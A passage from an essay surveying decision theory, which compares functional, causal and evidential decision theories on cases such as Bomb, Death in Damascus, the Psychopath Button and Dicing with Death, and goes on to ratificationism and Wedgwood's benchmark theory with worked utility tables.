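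*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) tries to specify how an agent could construct FDT's graph and what "do" means in it. In an ordinary causal graph, nothing the agent has observed lies downstream of her act, because effects come later. In FDT's graph, the hitchhiker's observation that she is in town depends on whether her procedure pays. If she keeps this observation when she varies her procedure's output, she refuses to pay. If she forgets everything downstream of the output, paying is worth 999 (1,000 for the rescue, minus 1 for the payment) and refusing is worth 0, so she pays. The post adopts the forgetful definition because it makes the hitchhiker pay, which is a weak reason, since the verdict was supposed to follow from the theory.

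The post recommends guessing the graph intuitively and then checking the guess against probabilities. For example, if two facts both depend on a third and on nothing else in common, learning one should give no evidence about the other once the third is known. An agent who is already certain of all the facts can't run this check. She would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance, or measure how much the facts' proofs have in common. The post says a proper formalization would not need the initial guess.

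FDT also borrows a fix from EDT. Suppose a fair coin decides whether experimenters wake a sleeper once (heads) or twice (tails), and she can't remember any earlier awakening. She may think tails twice as likely as heads whenever she wakes, because tails produces twice as many awakenings. If she also reasons that on tails her bet will win on both awakenings, she counts the second awakening twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1 when the fair odds are 2 to 1. EDT and FDT both lead to this mistake because they credit a choice with what every copy of the agent does. The fix is never to update on observations, which means the agent may learn from a calculation in its head but not from the same calculation on a pocket calculator. The post calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and leaves open whether there is a better way.

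### Procreation

Schwarz offers a case in which following FDT seems to make an agent's life worse. A man deciding whether to have children knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose the man values a childless life at 10, a miserable life with children at 4, and never existing at 0. Let c be his credence that his father decided by FDT. If FDT recommends having children, he exists and is miserable, which is worth 4. If it recommends against, he exists only if his father decided in some other way, so the expected value is 10(1 − c). FDT therefore recommends having children if c is above 0.6. CDT recommends against it whatever c is, because he already exists.

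Schwarz says that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this problem. This holds if both kinds of agent have fathers who followed FDT. A CDT agent then exists, happy and childless, because his father followed a procedure that he doesn't follow himself. If sons inherit their fathers' theory, a CDT agent's father would have declined to have him. So a defender of FDT can say that Schwarz's comparison leaves out everyone who was never born, just as counting only threatened agents leaves out the refusers whom nobody threatened.

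That reply won't help the man himself, who can be certain he exists and gains nothing by being miserable. The case is also a problem specifically for FDT. A theory like Fisher's counts only the effects of the agent's own disposition, and it lets him remain childless because his disposition had no effect on his father.

### Bomb

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result. He gives the following case to show that FDT violates it.

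An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation chose the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that she expected the agent to choose right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

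CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box because, if her decision procedure outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb in the box, so she saves $100. FDT therefore recommends burning to death to save $100, even when she can see that taking the left box will kill her.

Demski replies by evaluating the policy before anyone has made a prediction. An agent whose policy is to go left will die with probability 10⁻²⁴, while one whose policy is to go right will almost always lose $100. Going left is therefore the better policy unless dying this way is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. But unlike the gambler, this agent can still avoid the loss by paying $100.

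Another commenter on MacAskill's post points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the agent can follow the policy of going left when there is no bomb and right when there is one. FDT recommends this policy, which gets her the empty left box almost every time and keeps her alive if the predictor errs. If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't be sure she isn't the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she should still go right, because her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation and saves her life if she isn't. The commenter says updateless theory can't give this answer, because its utilities are for how the whole world goes and don't mark which copy is "me".

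Bomb is a counterexample to other theories besides FDT. Any theory that selects policies from the agent's standpoint before she receives her evidence, including Meacham's and Dai's, recommends the left box if the simulated agent saw a bomb. Gauthier's 1994 view does not, because the agent would be better off if she had never adopted the plan of taking the left box.

MacAskill suggests evaluating acts and dispositions separately, each by its own effects. On this view, which he calls global CDT, taking the right-hand box is the rational act even if a disposition to go left was the best one to have. Demski thinks the levels should agree, so that the best procedure selects the best policy and the best policy selects the best act. Global CDT gives us everything we might want to know about the effects of each, but it doesn't guarantee that a person with the best disposition acts rationally. Gauthier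 and Parfit had already disagreed about whether a theory should guarantee this.

### Small changes in a predictor

MacAskill also argues that a trivial physical difference can flip FDT's verdict. Suppose some process in the brain, like the smoking lesion, makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to be in their opaque box. FDT treats this as a correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose a person instead looks at the process and puts the money in if it indicates that the subject will one-box. FDT presumably recommends taking one box, although the only difference is that the process now affects the money through an observer.

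There are many cases in between. The observer might barely understand what she is doing, or we could make the process slightly more like a reasoner at each step. At some point in the series, FDT has to switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in a mechanism should change the recommendation.

Demski replies that every theory's recommendations can switch abruptly. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a slight change in the odds can reverse the recommendation, and a slight change in causal structure can reverse CDT's. But in those examples the two acts are almost equally good when the recommendation changes. In MacAskill's series, by contrast, if dependence is all or nothing, two-boxing is better by $1,000 just before the switch, and with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better by $979,000 just after it.

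FDT could avoid this if dependence came in degrees. Let d be how much the chance of a full box rises when the agent's procedure outputs "one box" instead of "two boxes". One-boxing is then better by $1,000,000d − $1,000, so the verdict switches at d = 0.1%, where the acts are equally good. Demski's fairy-tale example suggests he has something like this in mind. If dependence came in degrees, the objection would be no worse for FDT than for CDT. But FDT would need a way to measure d, and it has no way to measure the strength of the arrows without a method for finding them.

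### FDT and the six tests

FDT does much better on the six tests if we judge only its general rule than if we also consider the parts still missing from the theory.

| Test | The general rule | The unfinished parts |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't name the prompting case | Passes | Someone draws a graph for each case |
| Has an independent reason | Has one: accurate predictions vary with what they predict | No agreed reason for any one way of supposing a different output |
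| Needs no retuning | Same formula throughout | Nothing prevents redrawing an arrow to get a preferred verdict |
| Gives verdicts on new cases | Yes, where the dependences are obvious | Unclear for weak predictors and imperfect twins |
| Deals with the problem as posed | Passes, with no new desires or earlier commitments | Unclear for an agent who may be a simulation and cares only about herself |
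| Keeps correct verdicts | Smokes and refuses in XOR blackmail, but goes left in Bomb | Depends on the arrows |

The reason for the rule would be worth considering even without blackmail cases, because it is more than a wish to avoid paying. If two calculators are adding the same numbers, a person who imagines one showing a different sum should imagine the other showing it too. Defenders of CDT can accept this about calculators and still deny that an agent should decide on that basis.

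Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who must each pay $1,000 to vote and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Ten followers of FDT who know that they reason alike will all vote. CDT recommends voting to any agent who thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine will all vote, although Yudkowsky and Soares say that its followers won't vote unless they are already convinced that the others will. The case therefore favors FDT only if the agents start out almost certain that someone won't vote.

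Retuning is harder to assess. No one has shown that Yudkowsky and Soares changed an arrow to rescue a verdict, and the arrows in their own examples are mostly the ones a reader would draw. But their claim to need no adjustments depends on a rule for drawing graphs, which doesn't exist yet. *Operationalizing FDT* makes the hitchhiker forget she is in town so that she will pay, and it stops the agent from updating so that she won't count awakenings twice. It also reports that its version of FDT refuses to pay in logical counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money because a calculation came out one way and would have rewarded a willing payer if it had come out the other. Getting the agent to pay there requires a further rule.

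Updateless decision theory is less incomplete, provided the problem is already drawn as a game tree that includes the agent's choice wherever a predictor consults it. The agent then needs only ordinary probabilities.

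## Whether unstable choices refute causal decision theory

The revisions in the last few sections appeal only to people who reject CDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem or the blackmail case. A convinced two-boxer thinks CDT picks the right act and blames the predictor for her small winnings. But two-boxers also worry about problems in which deciding on the act that CDT ranks first gives the agent evidence that a different act would have better effects.

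### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper described the classic example, which Lu retells in *On Dicing with Death*. Death tells a man in Damascus that they have an appointment tomorrow. Death chose the place long ago, either Damascus or Aleppo, and cannot change it. If the man is in the other city, he will live a long life. But Death is very good at predicting where people will be.

Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and let p be the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo. Going to Aleppo is worth 100(1 − p) and staying in Damascus is worth 100p, so under CDT he should go wherever he thinks Death is less likely to be. Deciding on Aleppo is evidence that Death predicted Aleppo, so p rises and Damascus looks better. If he then decides on Damascus, p falls and Aleppo looks better again. *Death in Damascus*, an online article about the case, notes that this can send some decision theories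 into an infinite loop.

An act is ratifiable if it is still best by CDT's measure on the supposition that one has decided on it. Taking both of Newcomb's boxes is ratifiable, because an agent who decides to do so becomes convinced that the opaque box is empty, but taking both is still better by $1,000. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus.

Gibbard and Harper thought this instability was an oddity of the case and not a fault in CDT, according to Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*. For this case their answer is reasonable. The man will almost certainly die wherever he goes, so although CDT fails to give him a decision he can stick to, it doesn't steer him away from a better one. (FDT, which lets the prediction vary with the choice, tells him to save himself the journey if it costs anything.)

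### The Psychopath Button

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, describes cases in which there does seem to be a better choice. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath, and quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button.

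Egan gives no figures for this case, but Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, sets the utility at 0 for refraining, 10 for pressing if Paul is not a psychopath, and −90 for pressing if he is. If p is Paul's credence that he is a psychopath, the expected utility of pressing is 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p.

Suppose that p, Paul's credence that he is a psychopath, is 0.05. Pressing the button won't turn him into one, so CDT uses this credence for both acts. Pressing is then worth 5, and CDT ranks it above refraining. But if his credence in being a psychopath, given that he presses, is 0.95, then pressing is worth −85 once he conditions on pressing. CDT values the two acts equally when p is 0.1.

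Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational. In his view, someone with two options should not choose the one they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, unless the small chance of a good outcome is valuable enough to make up for it. He had accepted CDT because of cases like the smoking lesion, where EDT seems to recommend an irrational act, and he thinks the same kind of argument refutes CDT.

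Paul can't use the usual defence of two-boxing. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that she would have been $1,000 poorer if she had taken only that box, but once Paul has decided to press, he has to admit that refraining would probably have had better effects. This criticism uses CDT's own standard and doesn't rely on the argument from riches.

Egan also describes Mary, who is thinking of shooting Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She has practised, so she thinks she would probably hit him if she shot. But she knows that most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that ruins their aim at the critical moment. CDT recommends shooting if her credence that a shot would hit is above one half. Egan acknowledges that some people don't find it irrational for Mary to shoot, but says nearly everyone has the intuition about the button.

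In another of his examples, a time traveller wants a document that people believe was lost in the fire at the library of Alexandria. She could sneak it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. She is skilled and well equipped, so before she settles on a plan she may think that she would succeed if she tried to prevent the fire. But the fire happened, so she knows that any attempt she actually makes will fail.

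### Treating one's own leaning as evidence

John Cantwell replies that Egan's description of the situation is inconsistent with the description CDT evaluates. The reply is understandable, because Paul can't have both of the relevant credences at once. CDT recommends pressing on the basis of a credence of 0.05, while the judgement that pressing would be a disaster comes from imagining that Paul presses, when his credence would be 0.95.

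But he can coherently have a low credence in being a psychopath and a high credence in it *given* that he presses. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that he will press, and his credence in being a psychopath is 0.05 given that he refrains and 0.95 given that he presses. His overall credence is then 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.059, and pressing is worth 4.1. Cantwell also accepts that the example shows CDT can recommend unratifiable acts, which he regards as a problem about how intentions develop.

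James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius instead focus on how Paul's credences change as he makes up his mind. Let x be his credence that he will press. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 if he is certain he will refrain and 0.95 if he is certain he will press, so in general it is 0.05 + 0.9x.

1. Paul begins almost certain that he will refrain. Pressing is worth nearly 5, so he starts leaning towards it.
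2. If he notices that he is as likely to press as not, his credence in being a psychopath is 0.5. Pressing is now worth −40, so he leans back towards refraining.
3. He has no reason to lean further either way when 0.05 + 0.9x = 0.1, which gives x = 1/18, or about 5.6%.

This resting point is called a deliberative equilibrium. Schwarz puts it at a 10% credence in pressing because he assumes that only psychopaths press and sets Paul's credence in being a psychopath equal to his credence in pressing. In Death in Damascus, the equilibrium is an even chance of going to either city. In Newcomb's problem, the same procedure leads to two-boxing, since no change in the agent's credences makes one-boxing look better.

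Schwarz gives another reason to distrust the original verdict. Suppose pressing is the rational choice, and Paul knows that he is rational. Then he knows he will press, so he can't remain confident that he isn't a psychopath. He could apparently be in the situation Egan describes, with CDT recommending that he press, only if he believed he was irrational. It isn't obvious what ideal rationality requires of people who believe that.

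All of this assumes that Paul can tell which way he is leaning. Schwarz admits that one can perhaps imagine an agent who learns what she will do only by watching herself do it, but he thinks real agents aren't like this and ideally rational ones plausibly aren't either. The tickle defence of EDT also assumes that agents know themselves well, so anyone who relies on this assumption to defend CDT against Egan will find it harder to object when others use it to defend EDT in the smoking lesion case.

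### Whether deliberation is part of CDT

Schwarz thinks any sensible version of CDT includes this kind of deliberation, and complains that Arif Ahmed presents it as an alternative to CDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Soares and Levinstein (2017) call Joyce's account an extension of CDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. If the deliberation is an addition to CDT, Egan has refuted the original theory, and we should ask whether the addition is ad hoc.

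The account's requirement that Paul consider his own inclination to press is not an addition to CDT. CDT takes an agent's credences as its input, and it was never meant to let her ignore her evidence. Paul's inclination to press is evidence about him, and we would expect him to consider it even if he were only wondering whether to see a doctor.

But updating on this evidence doesn't by itself stop Paul from pressing. Suppose he has updated on everything he knows, thinks there is a 1% chance he will press, and already has his finger on the button. Pressing is worth 4.1 and refraining is worth 0, so the CDT formula ranks pressing first. To forbid him from pressing now, we need a further rule that he must keep deliberating until his credences settle.

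That rule also has some independent support, because CDT itself usually recommends thinking for another minute when doing so has no downside and will bring relevant evidence. This argument doesn't depend on the details of Paul's case and applies equally to someone buying a house. But it fails when delay has a serious downside. If the button will work only for the next second, CDT recommends that Paul press it.

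### What to do at equilibrium

At equilibrium, pressing and refraining are equally good by CDT's measure, but Paul still has to choose one. Joyce suggests either is permissible. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks pressing is irrational, but it is less odd than it sounds. If Paul is 90% sure he isn't a psychopath, pressing is a fair bet, with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 90.

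Arntzenius appeals to what he calls Piaf's maxim, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Since Paul would regret either pure decision, Arntzenius allows a mixed decision, which assigns a probability to each act. Schwarz similarly says that CDT recommends a state of indecision, which on his assumptions means that Paul is 10% inclined to press (1/18 with the credences used above). Some unconscious process then settles what Paul does.

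Ahmed asks how Paul could be fairly confident of refraining if he is indifferent between the two acts, and whether this would mean giving up his agency. Schwarz answers that someone choosing between two equally good piles of hay can resolve to take one, and then be confident of taking it while still being indifferent. He also allows that people may have less agency than usual in unstable problems, because they control how undecided they are and how probable each act is, but not which act they perform.

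Plommer has a more serious objection, which he illustrates with a bet. An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and has tossed a fair coin to decide whether both are cats or both are dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat would be fair, and so would a $100 bet that he is a dog. Now a friend proposes that you must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. You are then certain to lose $100. It would be a mistake to call this arrangement fair because it is a mixture of two fair bets. That reasoning averages the values of the two bets but ignores the correlation between which bet you make and which one loses.

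Plommer argues that Arntzenius makes this mistake about mixed decisions. At Paul's equilibrium, each act is worth 0, so a mixture of them appears to be worth 0 too. But if he ends up pressing, he is probably a psychopath, and pressing is then worth −85. The mixture is therefore worth (1/18) × (−85), or about −4.7, while refraining for certain is worth 0.

A defender could reply that psychopathy affects only how strongly people lean towards pressing, and that the final tie-break is pure chance. Paul would then learn nothing more about himself from the tie-break, and the mixture would be worth 0. But Egan's Paul believes that psychopaths are the people who *press*, so −4.7 is the more natural figure.

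The equilibrium also doesn't always favor refraining as strongly as it does with Schwarz's utilities. Suppose Paul is a fanatic, for whom killing the psychopaths and surviving is worth 1,000, while dying is still worth −90. He is indifferent when his credence in being a psychopath is about 0.917, so he is about 96% likely to press. Yet conditional on his pressing, the expected value of pressing is 0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 90 = −35.5. Anyone who agreed with Egan about the original button will probably think Paul should refrain here too, but deliberation leads him to press almost every time.

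### If two-boxing is right, is pressing right?

Ahmed rejects Egan's intuition. *Smokers and psychos* (Ahmed 2010) argues that Egan's cases don't refute CDT unless Newcomb's problem and similar cases already do. *Push the Button* (Ahmed 2012) supports this by arguing that Egan's verdict leads to intransitive preferences in another case.

Suppose that there is also a blue button, which kills all psychopaths but costs 1 to press. Pressing it is not evidence of being a psychopath. The argument has three steps:

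1. If Paul can press only the blue button or nothing, he should press it. At a credence of 0.05, it is worth 4.
2. If he has to press either the blue button or the original one, he should press the original. Both kill the same people, and the original is free. This choice has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the fee in place of the $1,000.
3. Since the original button is better than the blue one, and the blue one is better than nothing, the original button is better than nothing.

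Two-boxers should accept the second step, so it seems they have to press Egan's button. Noonan similarly argues in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option* that two-boxing is rational if and only if pressing is, but since pressing is irrational, he concludes that two-boxing is too.

Noonan's main example is Newcomb's Firebomb, which he takes from Egan. The opaque box certainly contains a million dollars and a firebomb, and the transparent box contains $1,000. A nearly infallible predictor has rigged the transparent box to set off the bomb and burn the million if and only if he expected the agent to take both boxes. CDT recommends taking both if her credence that the box is rigged is below one in a thousand. But if she takes both, she is practically certain to burn a million dollars.

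Schwarz rejects the third step of the argument that Ahmed and Noonan share, because it assumes that a button has the same value whatever the alternatives are. When Paul has to press one of the two buttons, he can foresee that he will choose the free one. He therefore becomes 95% confident that he is a psychopath, and the buttons are worth −85 and −86. When he can press only the blue button or nothing, his confidence that he is a psychopath stays at 5%.

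| Credence in being a psychopath | Original button | Blue button | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −85 | −86 | 0 |

Paul's preferences are transitive in every row. They seem to conflict because "blue is better than nothing" comes from the first row and "the original is better than blue" comes from the last. With all three options, he ends up in the middle row, never presses the blue button, and has the same 1/18 chance of pressing the original.

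Schwarz also finds the second step strange. If Paul has to press one of the buttons, all psychopaths will die anyway, so it is unclear why reluctance to pay the fee should be a sign of psychopathy. He thinks we would have to suppose that psychopaths tend to follow CDT.

Schwarz's reply is convincing, and it works against Noonan as well as Ahmed. It lets a two-boxer deny that pressing is the rational decision, and she can even use Noonan's own explanation. Noonan points out that before choosing in Newcomb's problem, she can say that taking both boxes will get her more than taking one would, whatever the opaque box contains. Paul can't say anything like this about pressing.

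### Choosing intentions

Adam Bales defends CDT by changing the options it evaluates to intentions, which, on his view, an agent will act on unless she reconsiders. CDT may at first favor forming the intention to press. But once Paul has this intention, he will think he is probably a psychopath and that his life is at stake. Bales argues that a rational person has a habit of reconsidering when much more appears to be at stake than when she formed the intention. Paul therefore reconsiders and decides not to press.

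This lowers his credence in being a psychopath back to 0.05, and pressing is worth 5 again. According to Bales, he should not reconsider a second time, because less now seems to be at stake than when he decided to save his own life. If Paul foresees all this, he won't bother to form the intention to press, because he would end up refraining either way and changing his mind would take some effort.

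Unlike the equilibrium account, this one gives the verdict most people want, that Paul refrains for certain. But the verdict doesn't come from CDT's formula alone. By that formula, Paul should press if he reconsiders his second intention, and only the rule about stakes stops him from reconsidering. Bales replies that people reconsider out of habit rather than by choice, so CDT doesn't apply to reconsidering. He also gives the rule some independent support with the example of a man who resolves while sober not to drive home drunk. The man shouldn't reopen the question just because the risk later seems minor to him.

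### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's own counterexample to CDT, Dicing with Death, adds a third option to Death in Damascus. A merchant offers to toss a coin that will decide which city the man goes to. Death can predict whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land. Survival is again worth 100, and the toss costs 1.

If the man tosses the coin, he has an even chance of avoiding Death wherever Death is, so tossing it is worth 50 − 1 = 49. If he thinks the cities are equally dangerous, going straight to either is worth 50, so CDT recommends declining the coin. If he thinks Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, going to Damascus is worth more than 50, and the reverse holds if he thinks Damascus is more dangerous. Going to one of the cities is therefore always worth at least 50, and CDT never recommends the coin, however little it costs.

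Yet people who choose a city themselves almost always die, while half of those who toss the coin survive. EDT recommends buying the coin toss at any price up to nearly 50. Unlike the man in the original story, this man can improve his chances by tossing the coin, but CDT advises him not to.

Lu defends CDT by asking how Death could predict people so well but not a coin. He thinks the story is incomplete without an explanation, and that once we supply one, it is no longer clear that the man should toss the coin. But a brain scan might reveal a great deal about somebody's choices and nothing about a coin in a merchant's pocket, so it doesn't seem incoherent that Death could predict one and not the other.

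Schwarz replies in *Dicing with death* that the man can't settle on either city for long, so he will end up undecided and something in his head will have to break the tie. Whether CDT does badly then depends on whether Death can predict the tie-break. The table gives Schwarz's average results, converted to the utilities used here.

| What Death can predict, besides decisions | Undecided between the cities (CDT) | EDT's choice |
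|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 50 | 49 |
| Only the coin | 50 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 49 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The third row is Ahmed's case. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there. If Death can predict the tie-break, an undecided man is certain to meet him, so being undecided is worth 0. Going straight to either city or tossing the coin then looks better than remaining undecided. But if the man is certain that he will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo is worth 50 and tossing the coin only 49. No decision or state of indecision is stable in this case.

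Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward" for CDT, but thinks it has some intuitive appeal. Suppose the man must give up his arms to get the coin. If he is sure that he will do so, he is also sure that Death's location doesn't depend on a prediction of which city he would pick. He could therefore go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favor the coin because they assume that one of the three options must be rational and see that neither city is.

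The man still has to do something. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, regards it as an open problem how causal decision theorists should respond when every option is unstable. Schwarz considers saying that decision theory is silent in such cases, or adding a rule for choosing among the unstable states. He notes that some of these states are better than others, measured by how well the man can expect to do while in them. Deciding to toss the coin scores 49, and deciding on either city scores about 0.

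A rule based on this measure would have the man toss the coin, but it would be odd for a causal decision theorist to adopt it. Someone who is certain to perform an act learns nothing more from supposing that she performs it, so for a settled decision the measure gives the same value as EDT, and it ranks one-boxing first in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer would therefore have to restrict the measure to cases where no decision is stable, and she would need a reason for that restriction besides its verdicts.

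## New choice rules for unstable problems

Some two-boxers think that Paul should leave the button alone and that the man pursued by Death should toss the coin. CDT gives neither verdict, and EDT gives both but recommends taking only one of Newcomb's boxes, so these two-boxers have looked for a third rule. In most of their proposals, the agent supposes that she has chosen an act and updates on that, as EDT requires. She then asks, in the spirit of CDT, whether a different act would have had better effects.

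### Acts that survive being chosen

In 1983 Richard Jeffrey, the best-known advocate of EDT, proposed that a rational agent should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent on the supposition that she has decided on it. The requirement is attractive because it seems irrational to carry out an act that looks wrong at the moment of decision. It also favors two-boxing, the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem.

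Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable, since each looks worse than the other once he supposes he has chosen it. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, objects that Jeffrey's requirement leaves Paul with no rational choice, although refraining is obviously the rational choice. We could waive the requirement whenever no act meets it, but then Paul would be allowed to press.

Schwarz has assumed that defenders of CDT should accept the requirement, but problems where even indecision is unstable have made him wonder whether they should relax it in some problems that do have a ratifiable act.

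Egan considered a two-step rule called lexical ratificationism. Under this rule, an agent should prefer any ratifiable act to any unratifiable one, and rank the acts within each group as EDT does. Both of Paul's options are unratifiable and EDT ranks refraining higher, so he should refrain.

Egan rejected lexical ratificationism because of a case that Anil Gupta suggested to him. In the case, most cigar smokers have a medical condition that would make cigarettes better for them than cigars, and quitting much worse. Most cigarette smokers would be better off with cigars, and would also suffer badly if they quit. Non-smokers do best by not smoking. Not smoking is the only ratifiable act, so the rule recommends it to everybody, including people choosing between cigars and cigarettes.

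In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow takes a problem with the same structure from Skyrms, in which an agent picks one of three shells after a perfect predictor has put money under them.

| | Predictor expected F | Predictor expected G | Predictor expected H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell F | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Shell G | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Shell H | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Shell F is the only ratifiable option, so lexical ratificationism requires the agent to take $1 when she could expect $9 from either G or H. CDT ranks G or H first unless the agent is already at least 89% confident that she will choose F, so it does not support the reply, which a two-boxer might make, that people who choose F never had a chance at $9.

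The blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) defends the ratificationist answer to Gupta's case. Only the final decision is evidence of the medical conditions, so if ratificationism persuades someone not to smoke, she probably doesn't have them, and not smoking is best for her. The post also reports Egan's reply that we want a decision theory to assess other people's choices too. It would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker that he should not have smoked, when his choice shows that he would probably have suffered as a result.

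Egan concluded that cases like Gupta's refute every form of ratificationism. Johan Gustafsson answered with a new form that, he argues, gets the smoking lesion, the button and Gupta's case right. Relaxing the first step of the lexical rule shows how this is possible. Suppose that step keeps every act that looks best on the assumption that the agent has chosen some particular act, whether the same one or another. G looks best if she has chosen H, and H looks best if she has chosen G, so all three shells survive and EDT then picks G or H. One-boxing never looks best, so the first step eliminates it.

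Any rule that uses EDT to choose among the surviving acts still has a problem. *Tournament Decision Theory* (Podgorski 2022) describes a predictor who put $10,000 in box A if he expected the agent to take A. If he expected her to take B, he put $1,000 in B and deposited $1 million in her bank account yesterday. Both acts are ratifiable, but EDT favors B because taking it is good news about yesterday's deposit, the kind of reasoning that two-boxers reject. Podgorski favors A, while Bassett (2015), who considers a problem with this structure in *A critique of benchmark theory*, thinks either act is rational.

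### Benchmark theory

Wedgwood's own theory combines an idea from CDT with EDT's use of conditional credences, which he defends with an example about belief. My evidence might make it nearly certain both that it is raining and that I don't believe it is raining. I still shouldn't believe this conjunction, because it would be false if I did. He thinks we should likewise assess a choice using the credences we would have if we made it.

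Wedgwood takes from CDT the idea that only comparisons within a state matter. The agent can't affect which state she is in, so he thinks it is irrelevant whether that state is a good one. Gandalf makes a similar point in *The Lord of the Rings* when Frodo wishes that the troubles had not come in his time. He answers that we can only decide what to do with the time we are given. CDT already fits this idea. If we add a million dollars to every act's outcome in one state, CDT's ranking of the acts stays the same, while EDT's may change.

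Benchmark theory therefore measures each outcome against a benchmark for its state:

**Benchmark theory:** Score(A) = Σ Cr(S / A) × [U(A & S) − b(S)]

Here b(S) is the benchmark for state S, which in the simplest version is the average utility of the available acts in that state. In the button case, the averages are −45 if Paul is a psychopath and 5 if he is not.

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath | Score |
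|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 − (−45) = −45 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0.95 × (−45) + 0.05 × 5 = −42.5 |
| Refrain | 0 − (−45) = 45 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0.05 × 45 + 0.95 × (−5) = −2.5 |

Paul should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $500 above the average in both states and one-boxing is $500 below it, so the theory recommends two-boxing however good the predictor is. When the agent's choice gives no evidence about the state, the benchmark lowers every act's score by the same amount, so the theory agrees with CDT.

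The simple version runs into difficulties when there is a third option. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may also walk away from both boxes. The benchmark then falls from $1,000,500 to $667,000 if the million is there, and from $500 to $333 if it is not. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing now scores about 329,700 and two-boxing 4,000, so the simple version recommends one-boxing. If we keep adding worthless options, the benchmark becomes nearly the same in both states and the theory turns into EDT.

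Wedgwood saw this danger. He notes that we could always do dreadful things, such as giving every penny to the politician we most despise, and he thinks such options shouldn't affect what is rational. He therefore suggests excluding from the average any dominated act and any act that the agent is practically certain she won't choose. Two-boxing dominates the other two acts, so it is the only one left in the example above.

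He denies that excluding dominated acts is ad hoc, because a dominated act loses to the act that dominates it wherever we put the benchmark. But without this exclusion, benchmark theory can rank a dominated act first, as it does in a case Schwarz gives in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*. In this case, you and your twin may each press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that you will choose alike.

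| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 | −35 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 | −30 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 | −40 |

Green scores highest, though you are certain to get less from it than from pressing neither. If we exclude green in advance, the theory won't recommend it, but Schwarz asks what justifies excluding an act that ranks first by the theory's own principles.

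The exclusion also does nothing when no act is dominated, as in another of his cases.

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $10 | 5 |
| Green | $0 | $10 | −$40 | 5 |
| Neither | $5 | $5 | $0 | 10 |

Benchmark theory recommends pressing neither button, which gets you nothing, even though pressing either one would get you $10. EDT and CDT don't recommend this. EDT allows pressing either button, and deliberation under CDT can settle on either. Pressing neither scores well in benchmark theory only because pressing green would be disastrous if your twin pressed neither, which lowers the average payoff in that state.

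### Comparing acts in pairs

Gallow, a two-boxer, compares acts two at a time instead of measuring them against an average. He thinks CDT rightly ignores what an act indicates about how much the world has already provided, but wrongly ignores what it indicates about how much the act itself will improve things.

On the supposition that the agent has chosen A, the expected improvement of A over B is

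I_A(A, B) = Σ Cr(S / A) × [U(A & S) − U(B & S)]

and she has reason to prefer A to B if this is greater than I_B(B, A), the expected improvement of B over A on the supposition that she has chosen B. The difference between the two, N(A, B), measures how strong that reason is.

- Pressing: 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85
- Refraining: 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × (−10) = −5

Choosing either act indicates that the other would have been better, but the expected shortfall is 80 greater for pressing. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, so two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing scores −1,000. With only two acts, these scores are always twice the benchmark scores, because the average lies halfway between the acts, so the two rules agree.

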